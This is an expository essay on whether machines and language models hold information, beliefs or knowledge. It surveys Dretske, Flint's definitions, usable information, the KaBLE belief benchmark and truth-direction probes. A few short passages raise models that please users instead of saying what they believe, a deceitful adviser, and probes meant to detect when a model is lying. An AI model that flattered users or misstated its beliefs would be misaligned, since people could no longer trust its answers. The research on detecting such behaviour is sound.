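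In *Probability and information*, Suppes objected that real instruments almost never meet this standard. Geiger counters miss some particles and register others that are not there, yet physicists learn from them. He also did not find it odd that information decays as it passes from one source to another, since people expect copying to introduce errors.

Dretske answered such worries by holding certain background conditions fixed. If we assume that the spring in a gauge has not broken, the reading can make a fact certain. He admitted that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic. This is a problem for an inspector, because two engineers who agreed on every physical detail of a gauge could still disagree about what information it carries if they disagreed about which faults to ignore.

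Dretske also had to explain how a machine or an animal can be wrong, since a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. He compared beliefs to symbols on a map. Blue ink stands for water because map-makers use it to carry that information, even if a careless one puts it where there is only sand. In his view, brain states acquire such roles through learning. When a teacher shows a child which things are birds and which are not, the child develops an internal state that responds to birds. If an aeroplane later triggers that state, the child falsely believes it is a bird.

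The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* sets out Jerry Fodor's objections. An aeroplane flying past just before the lessons ended would have set off the same state, so it is unclear why the state means "bird" rather than "bird or aeroplane". There is also no clear point at which learning stops and mistakes begin. Dretske could reply that the teacher meant the child to learn about birds, but then he would be using the teacher's thoughts to explain what the child's thoughts are about.

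Engineers may rely on their own intentions and treat a state they trained to respond to cats as meaning "cat". But this does not help with the vacuum, because its owner is worried about something nobody intended it to learn.

### Four definitions and their counterexamples

To make the problem precise, Flint imagined a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. Someone points to one region and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. A definition should explain what this claim means in terms of physics, without assuming which parts are agents or computers. Flint considered and rejected four definitions.

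The simplest definition is that knowledge accumulates when a region comes to resemble its surroundings more closely. This works for a ship whose crew is charting a coast, because the lines on the paper gradually take the coast's shape. But the crew could store the same chart as a computer file, which would be just as useful even though nobody looking at the ones and zeros in the memory at a single moment would see a coastline.

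Flint then tried mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another, however it is encoded:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, or how uncertain Y is, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left in Y once X is known. Suppose a sofa is equally likely to be in any of a room's four corners, so its position has 2 bits of entropy. If the vacuum's memory records only whether the sofa is on the left or the right, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. An inspector could estimate this without understanding the code, by moving the sofa many times and comparing its position with the state of the memory.

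Mutual information is too broad a definition of knowledge because almost everything has mutual information with its surroundings. Light reflected from the Earth changes a rock in orbit at the subatomic level, in ways that depend partly on what people are doing. Flint concluded that the rock acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs, but no knowledge of them. The vacuum's plastic casing would likewise acquire information about the sofa.

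Varma, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, questioned this kind of counterexample by comparing it to the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. The scrambled text has no mutual information with the message for someone who knows nothing about the key. Other unpredictable influences on the rock might hide the traces of human activity in the same way, so the amount of information depends on the probabilities we assign to those influences. The correction is fair, but ordinary noise rarely hides a signal as completely as a random key does, and the rock probably still carries some information about human activity.

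To exclude the rock, Flint next counted only information held at a digital level. In a computer's memory, many arrangements of electrons count as a 1 and many others as a 0. An engineer who knows the ones and zeros can predict the next ones and zeros without knowing where each electron is. The subatomic marks on a rock have no digital level of this kind.

A video camera is a counterexample to this definition, because a camera that stores everything it sees gains more information than a person who forgets the details but works out how things behave. The data processing inequality is a theorem that no computation on a recording can increase its mutual information with anything outside it. A vacuum that turned a month of video into a theory of its owner's moods and then deleted the video would therefore seem to have lost knowledge, even though it would be more worrying than before.

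In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint (2021) turned from what a system stores to how well its actions fit its circumstances. Suppose a go-kart's computer watches the track and plans for a right-hand bend, but we swap in a left-hand bend just before the kart arrives. If the kart usually takes a left-hand bend in 10 seconds but now needs 14 because it prepared for the wrong one, the 4-second loss shows that it had learned something about the track. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course, does equally badly with or without the swap. Adding a video camera to record the track doesn't change how this kart drives, so under this test the recording correctly doesn't count as knowledge.

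In the counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate chart, and then the ship sinks with the crew and chart aboard. The chart never affects what anybody does, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on the ship. Flint found that strange, because anyone who boarded in time could have seen the chart taking shape. Similarly, the vacuum's owner would want to know that it understood psychology before it acted on that understanding.

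The test may also attribute knowledge to a system that has none. A day of right-hand bends wears a kart's tyres unevenly, so the kart might then take a left-hand bend worse than if it had spent the day on left-hand bends. The tyres have adapted to the track without knowing anything about it.

### Whether the rock knows

Some readers thought that Flint had given up on mutual information too soon. In the comments on Flint's opening post, duck_master accepted that the rock knows about human affairs, because somebody who examined it closely enough could learn about them from it. On this view, the camera and the unused chart contain knowledge too. Another reader asked how knowledge could ever be absent. The reply was that a thing can lack knowledge of a particular fact if it has no relationship to that fact.

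This is consistent, but it doesn't help the vacuum's owner, who needs to tell a dangerous machine from its casing. duck_master then replied to Flint by separating knowledge in general from actionable knowledge, which a thing has when it represents a fact simply enough for an agent to act on it. Flint doubted that simplicity was the right test. Notches on a piece of wood that record the moon's position each night are very simple, but a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is far more useful, even when it is stored as a complicated computer file.

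Other readers doubted that physics alone could settle the question. Chris Leong argued that a collection of particles represents something only under some interpretation, and that the facts that matter depend on one's goal. Charlie Steiner argued similarly that we call the sunken chart knowledge because we expect charts to have readers. A definition would then have to account for who might read the chart as well as how its atoms are arranged.

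Flint agreed that knowledge is relative to a goal, but asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep truths about the universe that any intelligent species could decode. It would be odd if there were none. The difference may be how much work a reader would have to do to learn those truths from each object.

### What a limited reader can extract

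A year before Flint's posts, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had published a way to measure information that takes this work into account. They start with a set V of prediction methods, which are all that the reader is able to use. Each method f takes a text x, or no text at all (written ∅), and assigns probabilities to the possible answers y. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve, where the penalty is larger the less probability the method gave to the right answer:

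H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The usable information is the amount by which the text reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a spy intercepts a long encrypted message that names one of four equally likely meeting places. The sender used RSA, a cipher whose encrypting key is public, so a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the message. The spy can read English but cannot break the cipher, and so can do no better than give each place a probability of 1/4, for a penalty of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Once a colleague decrypts the message, the spy can give the right place a probability of 1, for a penalty of 0.

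| Reader and text | Uncertainty without the text | Uncertainty with the text | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited reader, encrypted text | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Spy, encrypted text | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Spy, decrypted text | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Decryption has created 2 bits of usable information for the spy, though it added no mutual information. With a one-time pad, by contrast, even a reader with unlimited computing power could extract nothing without the key.

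This measure handles Flint's counterexamples well. The computer file counts as informative for any reader who can open it. The rock has almost no usable information about human affairs, because no realistic reader could extract any. Turning video into a theory of someone's moods can increase usable information, just as decryption does. The chart on the doomed ship also counts as informative, because the measure depends on what a reader *could* learn from it.

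Usable information is also practical to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that a sample of cases is enough to estimate it with a known margin of error, provided V is not too complex. Ordinary mutual information, by contrast, is notoriously hard to estimate for complicated data.

But somebody still has to choose the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative", which makes Leong's point precise. Once we have fixed a reader and a question, how much the reader can extract has an objective answer. Flint can then distinguish the artefact from the rock, since far weaker readers could learn from the artefact than from the rock.

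The obvious reader for the vacuum's memory is the vacuum itself, or more exactly the parts of it that use that memory. To specify V, engineers would have to find out what those parts can compute. If they used their own best software as the reader, they would measure what they could learn from the memory rather than what the vacuum could. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a system may encode something in a form too tangled for a simple reader to use much of it. A low score might therefore mean only that the engineers chose too weak a reader. They might also get a high score because of information that the vacuum stores but never uses.

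The measure also requires a question, such as where the spies will meet, and the owner may not know what to ask about. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure that does not depend on a particular question. It counts the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, excluding whatever looks random to that observer. This helps explain how a description of the laws of physics differs from a random string that is just as hard to compress, which is another of Flint's puzzles. An observer could learn a lot of structure from the description but almost none from the string. However, this measure applies to the data, so it does not show how much of that structure a particular machine has learned.

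Usable information is an average, so it can be high even if some messages mislead. A related measure scores one case at a time, and it can be negative. If the spy gave the right meeting place a probability of 1/4 before reading a message and 1/8 afterwards, the message scored −1 bit. The measure therefore allows for misleading signals, which Dretske's definition could not count as information. But the spy has to know where the meeting really was to calculate the score, so the score cannot serve as a truth detector.

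A high average also doesn't show that what a machine stores is true. Suppose a file answers a thousand yes-or-no questions and gets every one wrong. A reader who can swap "yes" and "no" can extract as much from it as from an accurate file. If this file were in the vacuum, an inspector would have found plenty of usable information, but would still need to work out whether the vacuum swaps the answers before it acts.

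## Belief and knowledge in language models

A machine can store information without believing it, as a video camera does. Most definitions of knowledge require belief, so under them, whether language models know things depends first on whether they believe anything. Philosophers disagree about what would count as evidence of belief, and some think the question makes no sense.

### Objections to speaking of belief

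According to Millière and Buckner, sceptics usually hold that ascribing beliefs to a language model is a category error. On this view, asking what a chatbot believes is like asking what a number weighs, and people ask only because the chatbot's output reads as if a person wrote it. Fictionalists let users pretend that a chatbot has beliefs if this makes it easier to talk to, as long as nobody takes the pretence literally.

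Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that natural selection favoured people for leaving more descendants, not for believing the truth, yet people track the truth in some areas as a by-product, and models trained to predict could do the same. This shows only that models could have beliefs.

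Another objection is that engineers usually freeze a model's weights after training. The philosopher Grace Helton argued in 2018 that people believe something only if they can give it up when they meet strong evidence against it. A model with frozen weights might seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein answer in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that models learn within a conversation, for instance by doing better on a question after seeing a few examples of similar ones. They distinguish lasting states, stored in the weights, from passing states, produced by a prompt. Only the passing states respond to evidence, so by Helton's standard a model could have short-lived beliefs but no lasting ones. For example, if a user tells a model that Nvidia has a new chief executive, the model may answer accordingly until the conversation ends, and then give the old name to the next user.

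### Representations, and answers that shift with the prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein split the question of whether a model has beliefs into two: whether it has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act on them.

They find the evidence for representation strong. They draw five conditions from philosophical theories: the states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and owe their role to a process of selection, such as evolution or training. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. Using a probe, researchers could determine from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of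 1.7%. When they edited that activity to change a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. The model had not simply memorised games, because it did equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training.

Othello is a small, closed world with fixed rules. Millière and Buckner consider it more controversial whether models trained on ordinary text use a map of the real world in a similar way.

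Robert Stalnaker's account of belief requires more than a good internal map. In this account, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. A system that only produces text may seem too limited in how it can act to have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. The objection has also weakened since 2024 because many systems now connect language models to external tools and databases.

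Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially a more serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see a model as pursuing a single goal based on a single view of the world.

One proposal is that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so a session that plays chess and a session that writes poetry need not have anything in common. This preserves the idea that language models can have beliefs, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose a chatbot places Kōrakuen in Okayama in one conversation and in Osaka in another, after prompts that differ only by a comma. The two conversations would then contain two believers who disagree, and there would be no single chatbot whose beliefs a traveller could ask about.

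Alternatively, a model might give inconsistent answers because it is pursuing one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The inconsistencies would then arise because the model does not always say what it believes. But this explanation makes it hard to use questions to test whether models have beliefs, since any inconsistency can count as insincerity. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence on belief is inconclusive. They expect more progress from studying internal states than from studying behaviour, because engineers have complete access to a model's internal activity.

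### Belief as the best interpretation

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that nobody needs to look inside. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes what they call their Whole Hog Thesis, on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans, that can know, believe, desire and wonder. Millière and Buckner set out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

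1. People have a reliable everyday practice of recognising acts such as answering a question.
2. The same practice leads them to say, quite literally, that ChatGPT answers questions. This gives them a strong initial reason to think that it does.
3. Answering a question makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions.
4. So whatever justifies people in saying that ChatGPT answers questions also justifies them in ascribing those beliefs and intentions to it.

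The argument applies to chatbots the same standard that people apply to one another, since hardly anyone inspects a friend's brain before deciding that the friend believes something. But such everyday talk is often loose. Drivers say that a satnav told them to turn left without concluding that it has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT's behaviour, unlike a satnav's, is complex enough to need explaining by beliefs. The argument would then depend on what best explains the behaviour, so evidence about the network's workings would matter after all.

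Someone with good reason to think that ChatGPT has no intentions could also use the third step to argue against the conclusion. They could accept that answering requires intentions and infer that ChatGPT does not literally answer anything.

Everyday judgements may be unreliable here. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a survey in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. The more often people used it, the more conscious experience they attributed to it. Frequent users may have noticed something real, or fluent text may have made them less cautious, but the survey cannot show which.

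David Chalmers proposes looking for states that function like beliefs in some ways, without requiring them to share every feature of human belief. Researchers can do this while the larger dispute continues, but they still need to say which features matter.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein offer such a list. They begin by explaining why the usual ways of measuring belief do not work on language models. Economists can measure a person's credence in a statement by paying them according to the Brier score. Someone who reports a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.8 earns 84 cents on average by reporting 0.8 but only 80 cents by reporting 1, so people earn the most on average by reporting their real credence. A language model cannot receive the money and may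 have no desire for it.

Engineers can read and change every number in the network, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and helps determine the output. They count such a tag as a belief to the degree that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If beliefs explain why models perform so well, many of those beliefs should be true. An interpreter learning a stranger's language similarly assumes that the stranger is right about whether it is raining, though not necessarily about monetary policy. Because engineers could mislead a model by training it on falsehoods, Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is much harder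 to test.

The condition has a weakness because researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions. True claims about those questions also tend to have other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being something most Westerners believe. Researchers could therefore mistake a tag that marks one of these properties for one that marks truth.

The second condition, coherence, requires the tags to follow logic and probability and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. If a model has a credence of 0.9 that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should have the same credence that the dog is to the left of the cup, and 0.1 that it is not. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's credences in the two possibilities should add up to 1. But coherence alone proves little,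 because what most Westerners believe may also be fairly coherent, and so are the events of a carefully plotted novel. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations in earlier experiments, methods built on accuracy or coherence alone failed.

A tag is uniform only if the same method can read it whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants. With a uniform tag, researchers could find out what a model believes on subjects where they do not know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, because some models seem to represent truth differently even for affirmative and negative statements about cities.

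Uniformity is also the hardest condition to defend as part of what belief *is*. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because researchers cannot use a tag they cannot find and read. A model might store the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of truth.

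Finally, the model has to use the tag. Suppose a prompt describes someone going out in the rain who wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and a model recommends the umbrella. If engineers then push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends the newspaper, that would be evidence that the state had been guiding its advice. The test is harder to apply when nobody knows the model's goal, since a deceitful adviser with the same belief would not recommend the umbrella.

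No current method meets all four conditions, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no internal state that meets them. If so, they think it would be much less helpful to speak of beliefs. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street raised similar doubts about credences in 2025. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street argue that a model's reports of its own confidence depend partly on chance, that agreement between repeated answers depends on settings the user controls, and that there is no reliable way to derive credences from word probabilities.

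### Five definitions turned into tests

If a model does have beliefs, some of them may count as knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five definitions of knowledge into conditions that a language model can be tested against. In these tests, a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, for instance that the capital of Germany is Berlin rather than Hamburg. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues tried some of the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals.

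| Definition | What it requires of the model | Result for "platypuses are mammals" |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | It believes a true statement and everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that implies the opposite | Not known |
| Justified true belief | It believes a true statement, and its training text or sound reasoning supports the belief | Known |
| Knowledge as basic | The statement is in its "knowledge bank" | Not tried |
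| Intellectual virtue | It believes a true statement, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | Not tried |
| Successful prediction | It probably believes a true statement and the relevant things that follow from it | Known |

The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues concluded that it believed "platypuses lay eggs and mammals do not", which implies that platypuses are not mammals. So by the true-belief definition, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals.

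That conclusion follows only if "mammals do not lay eggs" means that no mammal does. In ordinary English, such sentences allow exceptions. People say that birds fly even though they know penguins don't, and a biology teacher might well give the same four answers as the model. When Fierro and colleagues asked for a step-by-step explanation, the model described monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, as mammals that lay eggs. This suggests that it, too, was allowing for exceptions. Its answer to "What is a mammal?" is evidence against this reading, because it listed giving birth to live young among the key characteristics of mammals. Asking whether *any* mammal lays eggs would have been a better test, because a "no" would have contradicted the model's other answers even if it was allowing for exceptions.

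Another of the model's answers, that platypuses "do not have hair" but do have soft, woolly fur, looks more like a mistake. Fur is a kind of hair, so the answer is at best muddled, yet Fierro and colleagues counted it in the model's favour.

The true-belief test would also be far too strict for people. It would require anyone who accepts the basic rules of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has thought of. The test is meant to capture Sartwell's definition, but Sartwell held only that a belief needs related beliefs around it, which is a much weaker requirement. Fierro and colleagues' prediction test, based on the work of J.L. Austin, is more realistic because it considers only relevant consequences and allows some errors. The model passed it because most mammals do not lay eggs.

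The test for justification may be too easy. Fierro and colleagues accepted the model's explanation because they judged its steps to be correct. But a model could produce a correct explanation without basing its belief on it, just as a pupil who has memorised that platypuses are mammals could look up the reasons afterwards. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the reasoning a model writes out can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right.

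Fierro and colleagues attribute two of the definitions to philosophers whose views differ from them. They attribute justified true belief to Nozick, who replaced justification with the conditions about what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. They attribute the definition of knowledge as basic to Williamson, who holds that everything a person knows is true. Their version does not require a statement to be true, and on one reading a model knows whatever it asserts.

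This affects how to read the survey that Fierro and colleagues ran alongside the tests. Of the 105 respondents, 50.4% considered themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 84% rejected the definition of knowledge as basic, but that is weak evidence of what they think of Williamson's view. The virtue definition was the most popular among philosophers, with 62% in favour, and 57% of computer scientists also accepted it. It is one of the hardest to test, because there is no agreed way to find out whether truthfulness motivates a model. Computer scientists were more favourable to defining knowledge as true belief, which 52% accepted, while 49% of philosophers rejected it.

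The two groups also disagreed about whether language models know anything:

| Question and answer | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know now? Yes | 11% | 34% |
| Do language models know now? No | 54% | 31% |
| Could they know in theory? Yes | 24% | 55% |
| Could they know in theory? No | 33% | 21% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or found the question unclear. The percentages should be read with caution because 11% of the philosophers is only about six people. Fierro and colleagues recruited the volunteers through mailing lists and personal contacts, and "now" meant 2024. Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that anything nonhuman can know, and the question did not specify whether "nonhuman" included animals.

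### Knowledge as an ability

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, avoid the dispute about belief by defining one kind of knowledge in terms of abilities. They argue that language models have "instrumental knowledge", the ability to produce appropriate outputs across a range of tasks, and contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Paul returned to instrumental knowledge in January 2026.

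A chatbot that can describe the gardens of Japan, compare them and plan a route between them would have instrumental knowledge of the subject. Yildirim and Paul see its success as evidence that it has learned the structure of these tasks. That structure may reflect causes and processes in the real world, so a model that learns it might acquire some worldly knowledge.

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied in 2024 that a map does not know the way home and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use such tools, but the tools have none. On this view, language models are also tools, and they perform people's tasks rather than their own.

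Goddu and colleagues add that prediction does not amount to understanding causes. Someone who repeatedly sees lights on a wall turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without realising that the lights come from a traffic signal outside, or knowing what would change the sequence. In psychology, "instrumental knowledge" normally means more than the ability to predict, and people and animals gain it by seeing what their own actions bring about. Goddu and colleagues argue that no amount of prediction can provide it.

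The comparison with a map is weaker than it looks. An accountant also performs other people's tasks but still knows about tax. A paper map does nothing until somebody reads it, whereas a language model can combine what it has stored to answer a new question. The argument about causes is stronger, at least against systems that only predict text. It applies less clearly to a system that runs a program, detects that it failed and revises it, because such a system gets information about the effects of its own outputs. Goddu and colleagues would still deny that it acts.

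Even if Yildirim and Paul are right, the traveller may not have been asking about instrumental knowledge. An ability to produce good answers about gardens sounds like knowing *how* to do something. To conclude that a model knows *that* Kōrakuen is in Okayama, one would still have to explain what connects the ability to that fact.

### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge comes closer to explaining how a model might hold a particular fact. Native speakers of English have tacit knowledge of grammatical rules that most of them could not state. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Davies set three constraints:

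- **Semantic description:** we can describe the system's inputs and outputs by what they mean.
- **Syntactic structure:** the internal states have features that go with those meanings and that determine what happens next.
- **Causal systematicity:** when the system's behaviour follows a pattern, a common cause inside the system explains it.

The last constraint distinguishes systems that behave the same way. Suppose two programs both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the city where the French president works, and the capital of the country that borders Spain to the north-east. The first stores a separate reply for each question, while the second draws on a single internal state linking Paris with France. Only the second program's answers have a common cause, so only that program could have tacit knowledge of the fact.

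Davies denied that neural networks could meet his constraints, and this is the most serious challenge to Budding. A network spreads information over many weights, each of which also helps with other tasks, so a pattern in its answers may have no single cause. Budding argues that some architectural features of language models do satisfy the constraints.

Research on small models supports both sides. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned one general mechanism for tracing the values of variables through short computer programs, whatever the variables were. But later studies of Othello-GPT found that it represents the board with many local rules, some of them conflicting, rather than one consistent procedure. A model may therefore have tacit knowledge of some subjects and not others, and researchers would have to check each case.

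Suppose a single internal state makes a model wrongly place the garden Kōrakuen in Osaka, however a user words the question. This state seems to meet the three constraints as well as a state for the right city would. Tacit knowledge in this sense may explain why a model's answers are consistent with one another, and may help engineers to change them. But for the model to know where the garden is, its answer must also be true, and Gettier's cases suggest that even a true answer would not be enough.

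### Telling "knows" from "believes"

Language models often have to respond to people's beliefs, whether or not they have beliefs themselves. If a patient tells a medical chatbot that they believe antibiotics cure colds, the chatbot has to recognise that belief in order to correct it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a benchmark of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, with true and false versions of the statements. Some tasks concern the user's beliefs, some a third person's beliefs, and some what one person knows about another's knowledge.

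In a simple case, a user writes, "I believe that Kōrakuen is in Osaka. Do I believe that Kōrakuen is in Osaka?" The correct answer is yes, although the belief is false.

*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, published in November 2025, reports results for 24 models. All of them had trouble acknowledging false beliefs that the user stated in the first person. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the user's belief was true, but 64.4% of the time when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The most recent models in the study were more than 90% reliable at judging whether plain statements were true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, so ignorance of the facts does not explain these drops.

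A score of 14.4% on such an easy question suggests that something is interfering with the answer. Developers train chatbots to correct falsehoods, and a model may respond to the mistake about Osaka instead of the question about belief. The earlier results fit this explanation. *Belief in the Machine* reports 80.7% accuracy on tasks about a third person's beliefs and 54.4% on tasks about first-person beliefs. A model that could not distinguish belief from truth should do badly on both. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that models represent beliefs as distinct from reality, though the links from these representations to the models' behavior are brittle.

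*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) tests the explanation more directly. KaBLE expresses beliefs with the verb "believe", whereas this study varies the wording across 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid the model to check the facts. The phrasing makes a difference, so the KaBLE scores are a poor measure of whether a model has the concept of belief, but they do show how it is likely to answer a user's ordinary question. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are also old by now, so current models may score differently.

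Suzgun and colleagues also found that models tested on KaBLE lacked a robust grasp of the rule that only truths can be known, which is harder to explain as a habit of correcting people. A dog can know where its food is without understanding this rule, so the result does not show that models know nothing. But it gives users a reason to be careful when a chatbot says that scientists, or the chatbot itself, "know" something, because the word may not imply truth as it does in ordinary English.

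## The search for a truth signal inside the network

A chatbot's answers are an unreliable guide to what it treats as true, so since 2022 several groups of researchers have searched the network's internal activity for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. They disagree about what they have found.

### How to train a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect statements whose truth they already know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and run each one through the model. At a chosen layer, they copy the list of numbers that the network holds for the last token, since only that position can take in information from the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. The researchers subtract the average list from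 each one and label the result 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An algorithm then searches for a set of weights, w, that predicts the labels:

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the list for one statement, and w · h multiplies each number in it by a weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns that total into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the lists had only two numbers and the algorithm had settled on the weights 2 and −1. A statement with the list (1.5, 0.5) would have a total of 2.5 and a score of about 0.92, while one with the list (−0.5, 1) would have a total of −2 and a score of about 0.12. The algorithm does not change the language model itself. If we picture each list as a point in space, w is an arrow, called the truth direction, and statements further along it get higher scores.

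Researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on and usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) equivalently defines this as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

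Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a probe that gave every true statement 0.52 and every false one 0.51 would have an AUROC of 1. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that a statement with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being true.

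### Early successes

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, published by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell in 2023, was one of the first such studies. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. Their probe was a small neural network, not the simpler linear kind described above. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it worked beyond the subjects it was trained on. The probe did well, and so did a version that Levinstein and Herrmann built for a larger model. That version classified between 69% and 97% of statements correctly, depending on the subject and the layer, though the highest figure was for statements about capitals that overlapped heavily with the training statements about cities.

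A probe of this kind needs labels, so researchers can train it only on questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a probe to make the following penalty, or loss, as small as possible on average:

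loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's scores for the "Yes" and "No" texts, and the loss is calculated from these scores without using the right answers. The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty that grows with the lower of the two scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

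The method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with questions that had been answered wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall, which suggests that the network still held the right answers when its output was wrong.

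Swapping the two ends of the direction leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine which end means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, so the method could not score below 50%. They suggested a way to choose without labels, but did not use it in these tests.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, again used labeled statements, but very simple ones, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They found a truth direction by subtracting the average activity for false statements from the average activity for true ones. In the two larger models they studied, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish word translations as correct or incorrect with more than 95% accuracy, even though the two topics have little in common except that statements about them can be true or false.

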